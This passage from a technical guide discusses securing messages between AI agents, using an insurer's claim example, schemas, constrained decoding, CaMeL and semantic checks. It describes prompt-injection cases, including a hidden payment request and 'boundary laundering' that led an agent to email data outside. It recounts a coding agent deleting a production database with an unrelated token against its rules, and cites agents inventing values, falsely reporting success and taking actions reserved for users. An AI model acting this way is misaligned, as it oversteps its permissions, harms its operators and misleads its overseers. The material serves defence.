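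NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets according to risk. For example, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer to the same request. The insurer's defence uses all four. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide to address this. The tenets are a sensible specification, but nobody has yet shown a complete system that satisfies them.

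The two protocols that matter most in practice are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Both reuse the web's existing security methods. The June 2025 edition of the MCP specification bases authorisation on OAuth but makes it optional. A server that implements it must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass a caller's token on to the next service, which prevents one kind of confused deputy problem.

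In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, which describes its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. Version 0.3, also from 2025, lets the publisher sign the card. The signature shows who published the card but doesn't cover the messages that follow, which depend on the connection and the login for their security. Neither edition required a grant of authority that travels with the task and narrows along the way, so a developer who wanted the insurer's envelope had to add part of it.

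PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* claims that, on many vendors' systems, attackers can register a false A2A agent or tamper with an MCP tool's description with little effort. The company sells a defence against both attacks, so the claim needs independent testing. It recommends the conventional remedies of mutual authentication, signed messages, single-use numbers (nonces) and signed agent cards.

### The PocketOS deletion

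In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes a 30-hour crisis that followed. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April. A report in the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

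The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found two credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it searched the code and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, according to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), but the token allowed any operation, including deletion. One call deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

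In an explanation quoted by ForkLog, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that its rules forbade destructive commands without an explicit request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about details that come from the agent's own explanation. Railway later recovered the data. Its founder, Jake Cooper, said the call had used an old endpoint that the company has since patched, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

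Railway's system accepted a genuine token for a genuine customer, so a stricter authenticity check would not have prevented the deletion. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it, whatever the agent's reasoning. A short lifetime would probably have helped too, because the token was stored in a file. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so a fresh token with a five-minute lifetime and the same broad authority would have been just as dangerous. For actions that are hard to undo, a credential's scope matters more than its lifetime.

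### What a valid envelope proves

When every field passes, the payment agent has verified that the message came from the holder of the assessor's key, that nobody has altered it since, and that the insurer permits the requested payment. All four faulty assessments from the claims example can still pass these checks.

The signature gives the payment agent no reason to hold the money, but it is still useful after a mistake because it ties the wrong amount to a particular agent, claim and time. The insurer can then find the agent's other assessments and knows that nobody changed this one in transit.

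Descriptions of OWASP's list differ on how much secure communication should cover. Microsoft's covers only authentication and integrity, while the one from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, also includes "semantic validation", which means checking what the messages mean.

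## Enforcing a schema at each boundary

Once the payment agent's software has confirmed who sent the assessment, it can check the assessment's form against a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields a message may contain, their types and their allowed values. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format of named fields and values that programs commonly use to exchange messages.

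Like the signature check, a schema check runs in ordinary code. It takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same answer for the same message.

### A schema for the water-damage claim

The insurer could use this schema for the handoff from the assessor to the payment agent:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "version":       { "const": "1.0" },
    "claim":         { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
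    "cause":         { "enum": ["burst_pipe", "slow_leak", "storm", "appliance"] },
    "invoice_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000000 },
    "excess_cents":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1000000 },
    "payable_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5000000 }
  },
  "required": ["version", "claim", "cause",
               "invoice_cents", "excess_cents", "payable_cents"],
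  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All six fields are required. If the assessor could leave out the excess, poorly written code on the receiving side might treat it as zero and overpay.

Amounts are in whole cents, and the field names include the unit, so the payment agent doesn't have to interpret currency signs, commas or rounding. Each amount also has an allowed range. With a ceiling of $50,000, the schema rejects a $4,800 invoice that the assessor misread as $480,000, but accepts one misread as $48,000. Ranges catch only large errors, so the $5,000 limit on this payment stays in the grant.

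The cause has to come from a fixed list, because a phrase like "the pipe had been failing" would leave the payment agent to decide whether the pipe burst or leaked slowly. JSON Schema allows unlisted fields by default. The last line turns this off, so a message with an extra field such as `new_account` fails validation. The version number identifies the edition of the schema that the sender used.

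The schema can check each amount, but it can't check whether the amounts agree, because standard JSON Schema has no arithmetic across fields. That takes an invariant, a rule that must hold among the fields of a valid message. The insurer can write this one as a line of ordinary code:

payable = invoice − excess

| Handoff | Schema | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes: $4,800 − $500 = $4,300 |
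| Fault 1 | Rejects: "about 4,300" is text | Not reached |
| Fault 2 | Passes | Rejects: $4,800 − $500 is not $4,800 |
| Fault 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Fault 4 | Passes | Passes |

Faults 3 and 4 get through because neither check looks at documents outside the message.

An invariant has to match the real rule, or it will reject correct messages. If a repair costs $300 and the excess is $500, the insurer owes nothing, but subtracting the excess from the invoice gives −$200. The code should set the expected payout to zero whenever the excess is larger than the invoice.

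The insurer could also drop the payable field and let the payment agent's software do the subtraction. That would make Fault 2 impossible, which is better than catching it. But an assessor that gets $4,800 minus $500 wrong may have made other mistakes too, and the insurer would lose that warning.

### Constraining the model as it writes

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to validate after generation: the assessor writes its whole message, and a validator accepts or rejects it. Constrained decoding instead stops the model from writing an invalid message in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time, and constrained decoding intervenes at every token:

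1. Software called a grammar engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token it could write.
3. The engine works out which tokens the grammar allows at this point and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. The software scales the remaining probabilities up so that they add to 100%, and picks a token from among them.
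5. The engine moves on to the next position, and the process repeats until the message is complete.

Suppose the assessor's model is about to write the payable amount. It gives a 50% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "about 4,300", 40% to the digit 4 and 10% to the digit 3. The schema requires an integer, so the quotation mark's probability drops to zero. The probability of the 4 rises to 40 ÷ 50 = 80% and that of the 3 to 20%. Fault 1 can no longer happen, but the wrong digit, 3, is now twice as likely.

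Masking tokens can introduce an error. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model about to write "89,000" when the grammar forbids commas. With the comma blocked, the model may continue with zeros and write "890000".

Geng and colleagues also tested constrained decoding by running six grammar engines on nearly 10,000 schemas they had collected, mostly from real software. On a set of schemas for function calls, a small Llama model produced valid output 90% of the time without constrained decoding and 96% with Guidance, the best engine on that set. On a set of hard schemas from GitHub, the figures were 13% and 41%. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but all its output for the ones it accepted was valid. It ran on a different model, so the comparison with the other engines is rough.

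Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. On most of the schemas timed in a benchmark hosted by the Guidance project, the model took about 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6 to 9 with Guidance, which skips the model when the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field name. Two other engines took between 27 and 47 milliseconds. An independent rerun would be useful because Guidance did best in most of its own project's comparisons, and the engines have had more than a year to improve.

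### Why the receiver still has to validate

Even if the assessor uses constrained decoding, the payment agent's software should validate the message on arrival, because it can't verify how the assessor produced the text. An attacker who controls the assessor can turn constrained decoding off, and a developer can remove it by moving the assessor to a provider that doesn't support it.

Grammar engines also let invalid output through. When Geng and colleagues ran four of them on the official test suite for JSON Schema, XGrammar permitted at least one invalid message in 38 of the suite's 45 categories. Guidance did so in only one category but failed to process some schemas in 25. A model can also reach its length limit before it finishes a message, which leaves the message correct so far but incomplete.

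The validator on the receiving side should be ordinary code that the sender can't configure. It should take its schema from the insurer's own store, because a compromised sender could otherwise supply a schema that its message passes.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

A schema would not be worth using if it made the assessor worse at assessing claims. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict output formats can reduce a model's accuracy. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% when it answered in free text and 49% when it had to follow a JSON schema, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89% either way. On classification tasks, a strict format was competitive with free text and sometimes improved accuracy.

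Some of the losses had mundane causes. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Claude 3 Haiku's maths score fell from 87% to 23% with a JSON schema, but about 60% of its JSON answers to those problems had parsing errors, which probably explains much of the fall.

Will Kurt replied that the experiments had used inadequate prompts and poorly made schemas. Geng and colleagues then repeated the three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and constrained decoding did not reduce accuracy. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

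Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a request for a format with enforcing it token by token. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two separately, testing six open-weight models on three reasoning tasks in four formats. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect appeared as soon as the prompt asked for the format. Enforcing it through constrained decoding added comparatively little. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did at least as well on average when the prompt asked for a format as when they answered freely.

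Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, got a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 hard competition problems, its average score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. But Lee and colleagues' schema had just one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the known values, the approach and a verified solution to every step. Haiku lost most of its points because it ran out of tokens before finishing.

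GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token allowance, so length isn't the whole explanation. Fan thinks a format does harm when the problem already takes the model close to its limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the same problems with or without the schema. On a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of only seven problems out of 133. Fan also reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

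The harm is clearest in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only described the JSON, 91.5% of the entries were right. When constrained decoding enforced the same schema, only 48% were. In one entry, the user wanted a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model booked 180 minutes. Every entry was valid in both cases, so a team that tracked only the share of valid messages would have missed these errors.

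In most of these experiments, letting the model reason first and fill in the form afterwards helps. Lee and colleagues found that doing this in two separate calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. In a separate run of Fan's test, it raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82%. The insurer should therefore let the assessor work through the claim in free text, have it write the six fields in a second step, and leave its reasoning out of the handoff.

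It should also avoid forcing the assessor to answer straight away through a tool call, a common way for agents to pass on work. GPT-4o mini scored 60% on Fan's problems in free text but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool, because it then wrote no reasoning. Running the 50 old claims from the assessor's baseline with and without the schema would show whether the schema still lowers accuracy.

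### Typed fields and injected instructions

A schema also makes it harder to attack one agent through another. In the confused deputy example, the reader agent copied a hidden request for a payment on claim 7710 into its summary. If the reader could pass on only a claim number, a cause from a list of four and two amounts, it would have nowhere to put the request. A field with four allowed values carries at most two bits of information, while a 500-character note can hold a complete instruction and a reason to follow it.

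Enforcing a typed schema is an example of what *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026) calls secure by construction. A typed field has no room for malicious instructions, so security doesn't depend on a filter recognising each one.

Typed fields don't stop false values. The hidden text could still make the reader report a slow leak as a burst pipe, or a $4,800 invoice as $5,400.

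Schemas lose most of their benefit as soon as someone adds a free-text field. Developers often add one called `notes` for whatever the schema doesn't cover, and the next agent's model then reads anything an attacker put there. A file name or a customer's name can also carry an attacker's text. If the claims handler needs the notes, the software can store them where only people read them and leave them out of the next agent's prompt.

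### CaMeL and text that an agent has to handle

Some agents can't avoid free text, for example because their job is to summarise a report or forward a letter. The CaMeL design, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, lets an agent process such text without letting the text choose what the agent does. It separates control (which actions the agent takes) from data (what it reads). At the insurer it would work like this:

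1. A planning model sees Dana's request to settle claim 2291 but none of the documents. It writes a short program that fetches the documents, extracts the cause, invoice and excess, calculates the payment and sends it to the account on file.
2. An interpreter runs the program. For the plumber's report, it calls a second, quarantined model, which reads the text and returns the cause. This model has no tools, so it can't pay anyone.
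3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the insurer's policy, which might forbid sending money to an account number taken from an uploaded document.

The hidden request about claim 7710 has no effect, because the program has no step for it and the report can't add one.

The planning model writes its program before it sees any data, so it has to know the form of each tool's reply in advance. The security of this design therefore depends on schemas. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add full schemas for tool replies to get reasonable results.

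CaMeL makes agents complete fewer tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but later tests showed a larger drop. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced performance the most on four of five models when there was no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave groups of agents 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Applying CaMeL to every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent had already committed to a plan when it found information that required a different one.

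The benefit also depends on the model. In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against all frontier models. Since CaMeL did not improve GPT-5.5's result in this test, the reason to use it with a model like that is its guarantee.

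That guarantee doesn't hold across an ordinary handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each used CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email its data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The orchestrator didn't act on the planted instruction, but it copied the summary containing it into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data out. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that still succeeded in the larger test.

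Their remedy gives each handoff one channel for instructions and another for data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The general rule, that information shouldn't become more trusted by crossing a boundary, suits zero trust well.

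Even with separate channels, CaMeL doesn't protect against false data. If the plan is to pay for a burst pipe and refer a slow leak to Dana, a false report of a burst pipe can still trigger the payment, because both branches were in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from when untrusted data affects the value only through a condition in the program.

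A fixed plan can also make ordinary errors worse. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a different machine or dates, and the agent that had called it continued anyway. At the insurer, an assessor might similarly ask for this year's policy, receive last year's, and continue because its program has no step to check the year.

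### Invented values and missing options

When a message fails validation, the software usually sends it back with an error. Gwen Davis, writing for GitHub, advises developers to "retry, repair, or escalate". The blog post *The Output Coupling Trap* recommends naming the exact missing or malformed field in the error. Sending the message back works well for Fault 1, where the assessor has the right amount but wrote it badly, but it can go wrong when the assessor doesn't have the information.

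Suppose the policy document fails to load, so the assessor leaves out the excess. The validator returns an error saying that `excess_cents` is required. The easiest way for the assessor to pass validation is to enter a common figure, such as $500, and subtract it from the invoice. The new message satisfies the schema and the invariant, and the payment agent can't tell that the excess is a guess. Constrained decoding can cause the same problem without a retry, because the grammar forces the model to write digits in that field whether or not it has seen the policy.

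In a test without retries, Lee and colleagues enforced an XML format on GPT-5.4 nano. The model often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", and its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points. This failure would be harder to spot in a number field, because a made-up number looks like any other number. Ray points out that retries can repair invalid JSON but don't correct a wrong answer in valid JSON.

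The schema above has this flaw. An assessor that can't determine the cause of the damage has to pick one of four. Davis's example of a schema for actions avoids the problem by including "request-more-info" and "no-action" among the choices. The insurer could likewise accept a second kind of message:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "version": { "const": "2.0" },
    "claim":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
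    "missing": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": { "enum": ["cause", "invoice", "excess"] }
    }
  },
  "required": ["version", "claim", "missing"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The assessor now has a valid way to report that it lacks something, and the validator's error messages should mention this option. Davis's version lists the missing items as free text, but a fixed list is safer here because free text would again let injected instructions through.

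The receiver also has to act on such a message. In a sample run that Peters-Gill and colleagues published, the planning model returned a `have_enough_info` field with its answer, but the program read only the answer. At the insurer, the payment agent's software should refuse to pay unless it has a complete assessment.

The option helps only with gaps that the assessor detects. In Fault 4, the assessor has no information about the amendment, so it would report nothing missing.

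### When sender and receiver use different versions

Agents change at different times, often because different teams or companies run them. Suppose the insurer had named its fields `invoice`, `excess` and `payable`, with all amounts in cents, and the assessor's developers then switched to dollars. The assessor would send 4800, 500 and 4300. The payment agent would read these as cents and pay $43. The types and ranges would still be valid, and the invariant would still hold because all three amounts changed by the same factor.

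A version number prevents this only if someone updates it when the output changes. *The Output Coupling Trap* suggests treating an agent's output like a software interface. Renaming a field, changing its type or removing a required field calls for a new major version, and adding an optional field calls for a minor one. Changing a field's unit or meaning should also count as a major change, even when the schema stays the same.

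The rule for minor changes doesn't work with a schema as strict as the insurer's, which forbids unlisted fields. An old receiver will reject any message that contains a new optional field or a new value in the list of causes. The insurer can avoid stoppages by first updating the payment agent to accept both versions for a while, and then updating the assessor.

The sending software should fill in the version number. Under constrained decoding, the grammar forces the assessor's model to write "1.0", even if the model's prompt describes a different edition.

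Tests for all of this are quick to write. *The Output Coupling Trap* recommends sending each agent messages that use an old schema version, lack required fields or contain unexpected ones, and checking that the agent rejects them with a useful error. These tests matter most when the receiver uses a language model to read messages, because the model will probably give a malformed message a plausible interpretation and continue.

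## Checking the meaning of a handoff

Faults 3 and 4 of the water-damage claim have passed a signature check, a schema and an invariant. In Fault 3, the assessor agent reports a burst pipe where the plumber described a slow leak. In Fault 4, it deducts an excess of $500, although an amendment had raised the excess to $1,000. To catch either fault, the insurer needs a semantic check, which tests whether a message's meaning agrees with its sources, its task or other messages.

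### What a message can agree with

| Compared with | Question at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Its sources | Does the plumber's report describe a burst pipe? |
| The original task | Did Dana ask for a settlement of claim 2291? |
| Earlier messages | Did the reader agent report the same cause and invoice? |
| Another agent's answer | Does a second assessor, working separately, fill in the same values? |

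The choice of what to compare a message with matters as much as the method. Fault 3 contradicts the plumber's report, but it agrees with the task, because Dana did ask for a settlement of this claim. If the reader agent made the mistake and the assessor repeated it, Fault 3 also agrees with the earlier message.

Agreement also doesn't show that a message is true. A message that faithfully repeats the plumber's report would pass even if the plumber got the cause wrong or wrote what the policyholder wanted. Two agents can also agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. *Silent Semantic Drift*, a blog post by normalphd, gives the example of an order for "the standard concentration" of a product. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent each look up "standard" in their own catalogue and confirm the order, although the catalogues differ. The post has no data, but the example suggests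 a simple precaution, which is to put the actual concentration and its unit in the message.

Agents can't be relied on to make these comparisons themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found that agents in the teams it examined occasionally repeated a calculation but never verified another agent's claims about the state of their environment. One agent's false report of "no access" led the whole group to stop retrying. A separate component at the boundary should therefore do the check.

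The checker should fetch the documents from the insurer's own store, because a compromised assessor could supply altered extracts. It also needs sentences to compare with those documents, and a template can turn the typed fields into claims such as "The damage in claim 2291 came from a burst pipe". Since the checker reads documents that customers upload, hidden instructions in them can target it too. It should therefore be unable to make payments, and should send other agents only a verdict from a fixed list.

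### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a source passage and a claim, and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Software compares these probabilities with thresholds to reach a verdict. The models are usually small, so a check takes far less compute than a call to a large language model.

For Fault 3, the passage might read "The joint behind the sink had leaked slowly for several months", while the claim is that a burst pipe caused the damage. A good entailment model should classify this as a contradiction. For Fault 4, the excess is $500 in both the original policy and the claim, so the model classifies the claim as supported.

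Even giving the model the amendment may not be enough, because the verdict depends on how the software combines sources. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) counts a detail as supported if any one source supports it with a probability of at least 0.50. That rule suits the paper's purpose of measuring how many details agents invent, but at the insurer, the old policy would still support the $500. A contradiction from any document in force should override support from another.

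Entailment models can also miss a serious omission. Suppose the plumber wrote that a joint had leaked for months before the pipe burst. A message saying only that a pipe burst would pass, but it leaves out the leak, which may decide whether the policy covers the damage. Cao and Dou detect such changes by running the model in both directions. If the source and the message support each other, they mean roughly the same thing. If only the source supports the message, the message has lost something, and if only the message supports the source, it has added something. Every summary loses something, so the insurer should limit the reverse test to short, important statements, such as the plumber's finding on the cause.

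Cao and Dou tuned the thresholds on 145 human-reviewed examples and found that 0.30 for support and 0.65 for contradiction were the most accurate. They also found that swapping the two texts could change the contradiction score, although a contradiction logically holds in both directions. The scores are approximate, and an insurer would have to choose its own thresholds using real claims.

### Embedding similarity

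An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The calculation takes almost no time, and the insurer can prepare the vectors for its documents in advance.

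The similarity score reflects the subject more than the exact claim, so a negation or a changed number may barely move it. Suppose a toy model uses vectors of three numbers, where the first two represent the subject and the third represents whether the policy covers the damage. "The policy covers this leak" is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), and "The policy does not cover this leak" is (0.8, 0.6, −0.1). Their similarity is 0.99 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.98, although they mean opposite things. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without a clear meaning for each, but they often have the same problem.

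This makes similarity a poor check for Fault 3. A burst pipe and a slow leak are both plumbing failures that cause water damage, so a threshold loose enough to accept ordinary rewording would probably also accept swapping one for the other. In Fault 4, the message and the original policy give the same excess, so comparing the two amounts would show no difference.

The same weakness is useful in a search. "The excess is $500" and "The excess is $1,000" have similar vectors, so a search for passages like the first can turn up an amendment that contains the second. An entailment model or ordinary code can then compare the two.

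### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when it gets the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. A checker puts the same question to the model several times and groups the answers by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates:

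semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the share of the answers in group c. (A fuller version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it.)

Suppose the insurer asks the assessor's model ten times what caused the damage. Grouped by meaning, six answers describe a burst and four describe a slow leak. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, so the checker should flag the claim. If all ten answers describe a burst, the entropy is 0, even if each is worded differently. Counting wordings instead of meanings would then give ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and raise a false alarm. For a field with fixed values, such as `cause`, the software can skip the grouping and count the values.

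The method takes about ten model calls per question, and a low score shows only that the model is consistent. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which vary from one answer to the next. It would catch Fault 3 if the assessor had misread the report by chance, but not if the model always interprets "failed joint" as a burst, or if hidden text in the report pushes every answer the same way. In Fault 4, the model would answer $500 all ten times because it never receives the amendment, and the entropy would be 0.

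### A judge model with a written rubric

A judge is a language model that receives the message, the sources and a rubric, which is a list of questions or criteria. It returns a verdict on each item. A rubric for the assessor's message could be:

1. Does the plumber's report describe the cause given in the message? Quote the sentence.
2. Does the excess agree with the policy and with every amendment in force on the day of the damage?
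3. Which documents that could change the payment did the assessor not use?

Ordinary code can check whether the sentence quoted in the first item appears in the report. This catches invented evidence, but it doesn't prove that the judge understood the sentence.

A judge is more flexible than an entailment model because it can combine several passages and apply the policy's conditions. It also takes more compute, since a large model has to read all the documents for every message. The first question should expose Fault 3. The second exposes Fault 4 only if the judge has the amendment, and the third helps only if the judge can search the insurer's files or at least see a list of what they contain.

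Judges can miss errors, and they follow instructions inconsistently. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested monitors, which are models that decide whether to approve an agent's action. When a summary omitted the note that an authorisation was unverified, monitors that had previously heeded the note approved risky actions more often. Some models followed an instruction to distrust unverified claims, but others refused too many actions or remained vulnerable to the omission. The paper recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as structured data, so that a summary can't drop it. The insurer's software should fill in that field, not the assessor's model.

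### Redundant agents

The insurer can also use redundant agents, as ASD's ACSC and its partners advise. A second assessor works on the claim from scratch, and ordinary code compares the two sets of fields.

The second assessor should receive the task and the original documents. If it starts from the reader agent's summary, it inherits that agent's mistakes, and if it sees the first assessor's answer, it may just agree with it. The method roughly doubles the cost of an assessment.

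For Fault 3, a second assessor that reads the plumber's report correctly will enter `slow_leak` where the first entered `burst_pipe`. The code has to compare every field, because both assessors could still arrive at $4,300. For Fault 4, two copies of the same agent are likely to overlook the same amendment. A second agent is more useful if it follows a different procedure, such as starting from a list of every document attached to the policy.

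| Method | Cost per message | Fault 3: slow leak | Fault 4: overlooked amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Low | Should catch it, given the plumber's report | Only if the checker has the amendment |
| Embedding similarity | Very low | Probably misses it | Misses it, but can help to find the amendment |
| Semantic entropy | About ten model calls | Catches it if the misreading was a matter of chance | Misses it |
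| Judge with a rubric | One long model call | Should catch it, given the plumber's report | Only if the judge has the amendment or looks for it |
| Redundant agent | A second assessment | Catches it if the second agent reads the report correctly | Only if the second agent looks for amendments |

To check the cause of the damage, the insurer could reasonably run an entailment model on every claim and pay for a judge or a second assessor only when the result is unclear or the amount is large.

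### Finding what the message leaves out

None of these methods catches Fault 4 unless the comparison includes the amendment. For a known type of document, ordinary code is the best way to include it. The code can query the policy database for every amendment in force on the day of the damage and give them all to the checker. If the database also stores the current excess as a number, the code can compare $500 with $1,000 directly, without a language model.

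The insurer can also check the assessor's actions instead of its conclusions. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The assessor's approved baseline includes a search for amendments on every claim, so the payment agent's software can refuse an assessment if the log contains no such search. This check takes little effort and would also reveal an assessor that had drifted.

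The log must come from outside the agent, because an agent with its own signing key can sign a false account of its work. *PCM* (2026) proposes a message protocol that sends the agent's tool calls through a signing service the agent can't control, so a factual statement can point to a signed record of the tool call behind it. At the insurer, the record could prove that the assessor ran the search and what the search returned, but not that the assessor read the results correctly.

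Agents' own reports of success are a poor substitute for evidence that the work is correct. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) used mechanical tests to re-examine ten software fixes that agents had marked "PASS", and four failed. In two of the four, the agent may have fixed the code correctly but named the wrong file. Ten fixes are far too few to establish a general failure rate.

Asking an open question such as "What is missing?" can reveal omissions that nobody anticipated, but it will also produce false alarms, because almost any file could contain more. If nobody filed the amendment, no check at this handoff will find it.

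### Small changes along a chain

When a task passes through several agents, the obvious approach is to compare each message with the one before. Suppose Dana's instruction about the claim goes through four messages:

1. "Pay claim 2291 only if the plumber's report confirms a sudden burst."
2. "Pay claim 2291 once the plumber's report has confirmed the burst."
3. "Pay claim 2291 once the plumber's report on the burst is in."
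4. "The plumber's report on the burst is in, so pay claim 2291."

Each message is a plausible rewording of the previous one, and a checker that tolerates ordinary paraphrase could pass all three changes. But the first message forbids the payment if the report describes a slow leak, and the fourth orders it regardless. Amounts can also drift: if a check tolerates a 5% change at each handoff, four handoffs can turn a $4,800 estimate into $4,800 × 1.05⁴ ≈ $5,834.

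Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of weakening in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. They first confirmed that an earlier agent had correctly identified an unmet safety requirement, then varied how the handoff described it. Summaries and plans repeatedly turned the requirement into a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and set aside. Every requirement survived when the handoff carried it as a state that restricted the next action.

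To measure how changes accumulate, Cao and Dou passed claims with no clear supporting evidence through five agents, each of which had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. When the same model filled all five positions, the share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell from 75% after the first agent to 63% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, it fell from 94% to 31%, and the final outputs contradicted the original claim in 21% of cases. More than half of the drop in equivalence came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, so the result is as much evidence about that model as about long chains. All five models were small, and asking for a "verified" summary without providing evidence may have encouraged them to add things.

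Cao and Dou then attached to each claim a record of its source, evidence, support status and history. In the mixed chain, 96% of the final outputs were now equivalent to the original claim. Cao and Dou didn't test which part of the record helped. The new format also required the agents to return the claim in its own field, which may have encouraged them to copy it.

The checker should compare every message with the approved task to stop small changes from adding up. Similarly, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to monitor for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. The insurer could store Dana's original instruction where no agent can edit it. Comparing the fourth message with that instruction would show that the condition has been dropped.

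Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this remedy in *MasDrift*. They gave groups of agents 600 office tasks that reserved certain actions for the user. For example, the agents could prepare a batch of supplier payments but not issue them. Nobody attacked the agents. The system took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors above the working agents, and in 19.8% with three levels. A single agent with the same tasks and tools did so in at most 1%.

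Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. The first turned the user's original request into a policy, kept it outside the group and checked every tool call against it. The second passed the policy from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow it but not widen it.

| | Policy from the original request | Policy passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | Fewer with every set of models, but not zero | None |
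| Necessary tool calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Change in task completion | At most 4.5 percentage points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |
| Extra tokens | 7% to 19% | 16% to 42% |

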